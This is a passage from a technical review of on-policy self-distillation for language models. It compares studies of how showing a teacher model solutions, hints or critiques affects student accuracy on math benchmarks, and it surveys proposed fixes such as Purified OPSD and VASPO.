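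Whether the student writes in thinking mode or direct mode during training has a clearer effect than which kind of model it is. When Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on thinking-mode responses, its score on thinking-mode tests fell from 59.1% to 53.2%. Training on direct-mode responses left its score on the same tests almost unchanged, at 59.0%. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* With identical problems and solutions, training on short direct responses improved Qwen3-1.7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, while training on long thinking-mode responses made both worse.

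Their results also complicate the explanation based on doubt. In Qwen3-1.7B, teachers that saw the solution discouraged words of reconsideration in both modes, yet only thinking-mode training did harm. When the researchers removed or reduced the loss at those words, the student's use of them changed by about 1% at most and accuracy didn't improve. But they ran this test only with direct-mode training, which hadn't done harm in the first place. Changes in the use of these words may result from a broader change in how the student reasons.

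### What the teacher can do with a solution

OPSD assumes that a model with the solution can judge an attempt made without it. In October, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested this assumption in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. They gave the teacher the question alone, with another problem's solution, or with the correct solution. The teacher had to solve level-5 MATH problems that the model had failed in 12 attempts, or continue a student's response from just after an error. Two other language models judged the results.

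| Task and model | Question only | Another problem's solution | Right solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving failed problems, 1.7B | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| Solving failed problems, 4B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| Solving failed problems, 8B | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |
| Recovering from an error, 1.7B | 48.5% | 41.5% | 74.5% |
| Recovering from an error, 4B | 66.0% | 51.0% | 88.5% |
| Recovering from an error, 8B | 63.0% | 53.5% | 88.5% |

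The right solution helped the teacher a great deal and an unrelated one didn't, so the teacher was using the solution's content. But even with a worked solution in its prompt, it failed on more than a third of the hard problems. A third of its confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution it was given, and fewer than half were complete arguments on their own.

The teacher was poor at noticing errors. For each model size, Qiu and Agarwal showed it 200 pairs of partial responses, one cut off before an error and the other after it, and asked whether each was correct so far. When it could see the solution, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the wrong ones. It judged both responses correctly in 6.5% to 13% of pairs, which was not reliably better than when it saw only the question. It had apparently recovered from errors by solving the problem again, without necessarily finding what was wrong.

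OPSD uses the teacher's probabilities rather than its explicit verdicts, so the researchers tested those as well. From a point just before an error, the student wrote four continuations of 128 tokens. The researchers picked one by the student's own probabilities and one by how much more probability the teacher, which was shown the solution, gave it than the student did. They then measured how often the student succeeded from each. The teacher's choice raised success from 57.4% to 63.1% for the smallest model. For the larger two, the differences were 0.7 and −1.2 points, both within the noise, so access to the solution didn't reliably help the teacher pick the better continuation.

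### Information or thinking style

If the teacher and student start with the same weights, prompt and mode, their predictions are identical and the loss is zero. But a teacher in thinking mode makes different predictions from a student in direct mode, even if the teacher isn't shown the solution. Researchers can therefore remove the solution from the teacher's prompt and measure how much of the gain remains.

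Qiu and Agarwal found that much of the gain remained, and some of it grew, when the teacher saw only the question. They trained direct-mode students with a thinking-mode teacher for 100 steps, then tested the students in direct mode on five competitions. Students whose teacher had seen only the question scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher at the three model sizes than students whose teacher had also seen the solution, although the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. When the students were tested in thinking mode, the differences were small and went in both directions. Qiu and Agarwal use the term "reasoning arbitrage" for the way the student learns to do in direct mode some of what the same model can already do in thinking mode. When the teacher, student and test all used the same mode, standard OPSD gave no lasting improvement.

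Zhang, Chow and colleagues tested students in thinking mode, as in the original method. After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points on problems like those in training when the teacher had no reference, 1.7 when the teacher had a wrong answer, and 3.1 when the teacher had the most useful reference.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in November, arguing in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that the cap on the divergence can push the student away from its teacher. In the two-word example, "multiply" contributes 0.75 × log 7.5, or about 1.51, to the divergence. A cap of 0.05 replaces this term with a constant, which has no gradient. The remaining term, 0.25 × log(0.25/0.90), gets smaller as "cancel" becomes more probable. Training therefore pulls the student toward giving "cancel" 92.5% and "multiply" 7.5%, further from the teacher's 25% and 75%.

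In experiments with both copies in direct mode, uncapped training shortened Qwen3-1.7B's responses from about 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and lowered its AIME 2024 score from 14.8% to 9.4%. Capped training moved the students away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B's responses grew from 5,800 to 13,200 tokens, and its score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

They then reversed the method, training each student toward a distribution that exaggerates its disagreements with the teacher. The three models reached peak scores of 39.6%, 65.8% and 73.3%. A stronger reversal that used solutions to unrelated problems worked about as well, with scores of 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% after 30 steps. When training continued, responses hit the length limit and scores fell.

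The reversal seems mostly to have taught the models to think at length with thinking mode off. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the untrained models already scored 51.5%, 74.9% and 75.8% on the same competition in thinking mode.

The title of this work is too strong, though. He, Li and colleagues tested only on AIME 2024, with one training run per setting, and used a cap of one ten-millionth. Zhang, Chow and colleagues and Qiu and Agarwal used 0.05, which lets small disagreements still push training in the intended direction. The content of the solution also mattered in some experiments. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues replaced the correct reference with one of equal length from another problem, Qwen3-1.7B lost about 2 points. After 50 steps, SmolLM3-3B scored 2 points higher with a full chain of reasoning than with no reference.

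### Which information to show the teacher

In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of information on the same training problems. A large language model read each solution and wrote three short hints that left out the answer. One named a strategy, another suggested a way to view the problem without choosing a method, and the last gave only the problem's category. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the three competitions, using the best checkpoint for each.

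| Teacher's information | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Way to view the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Bare answer | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The full solution was best for the smallest model, and a short hint was best for each of the others. The differences were small. Over three training runs, the category hint beat the full solution by an average of 1.0 point at 4 billion parameters and 0.5 at 8 billion, again using the best checkpoints. At the final checkpoint, its lead at 8 billion was only 0.2 points and varied widely between runs.

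A category hint averages 18 tokens and gives almost no information about how to solve the problem, yet it worked about as well as a 657-token solution. Tian and colleagues didn't train a student whose teacher had no hint. Judging by studies that did, much of the improvement over the untrained models probably has little to do with the hints.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues included that control and gave every reference the same final answer. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points with no reference, 2.4 with a bare answer, 2.2 with the central method, 2.8 with the key steps, 3.1 with a polished solution and 2.4 with the full chain of reasoning. The polished solution had the clearest advantage over no reference, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several references.

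Kaur and colleagues found that, for thinking models, showing the teacher a bare answer gave smaller gains than showing it a full solution under tight length limits, but kept the students closer to their original performance under generous ones. Robert and Qader had ranked the bare answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, because the student can't reconstruct it. These results don't support that placement, though Robert and Qader had warned that their ranking might contain errors.

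Feedback on the student's own attempt may be more useful than any fixed reference. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. A teacher that saw this critique produced students 5.3 points better than one that saw the reference solution. The reference solution shifted the teacher's predictions at every token, including the correct ones, while the critique concentrated the changes where the student had gone wrong. Qiu and Agarwal found that a teacher shown the solution does this badly. The critique method depends on a critic that can find the errors.

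### Attempts to fix the method

Purified OPSD, by Shen and colleagues, reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from having the solution, and keeps the target close to what the untrained model would predict from the question. Qiu and Agarwal tested it in the setting that usually does harm, with teacher and student both in thinking mode. After 100 steps, the three Qwen3 models scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting level, while standard OPSD left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. An OLMo model that started at 55.8% rose to 58.5% with the purified target and fell to 52.4% with the ordinary one, using the same divergence for both. A teacher without the solution could have taught these students nothing, since its predictions would have matched theirs at the start, so these gains are the best evidence that a solution can provide useful token-by-token guidance.

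Training on explicit corrections was less successful. Qiu and Agarwal had GPT-5.6 Sol mark errors in the student's responses and write repair instructions. The teacher then wrote corrections starting from the marked errors. Students fine-tuned on these corrections became better at predicting them, but not reliably better at recovering from errors. Training on corrections alone lowered competition scores by 7.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The recovery tests used only 25 and 20 questions, most of which the models could already solve.

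Tan and Hong replaced the reference solution with one of the student's own correct responses. Their method shows the teacher the shortest correct response in a GRPO group and has it score the beginning of the longest wrong one. With this method, Qwen3-8B reached 65.6%, compared with 64.8% with OPSD and 64.0% with GRPO, though OPSD remained better overall for the smaller models. The method needs no written solution, but it has nothing to show the teacher when every attempt fails.

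VASPO, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, builds on PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning that trains a second model, the critic, to predict rewards. In VASPO, the critic receives the solution along with the student's unfinished response, and predicts how likely the student is to finish correctly without help. The exact posterior requires this success probability, but a prompted teacher doesn't account for it. If the critic predicts 30% at some token and the response turns out to be correct, that token gets an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The self-teacher can then scale some of the positive advantages up or down by at most 20%, but can't change their sign. Over six mathematics benchmarks, VASPO scored 2.6 points higher than PPO with an instruction-tuned Qwen model and 1.8 points higher with an OLMo model.
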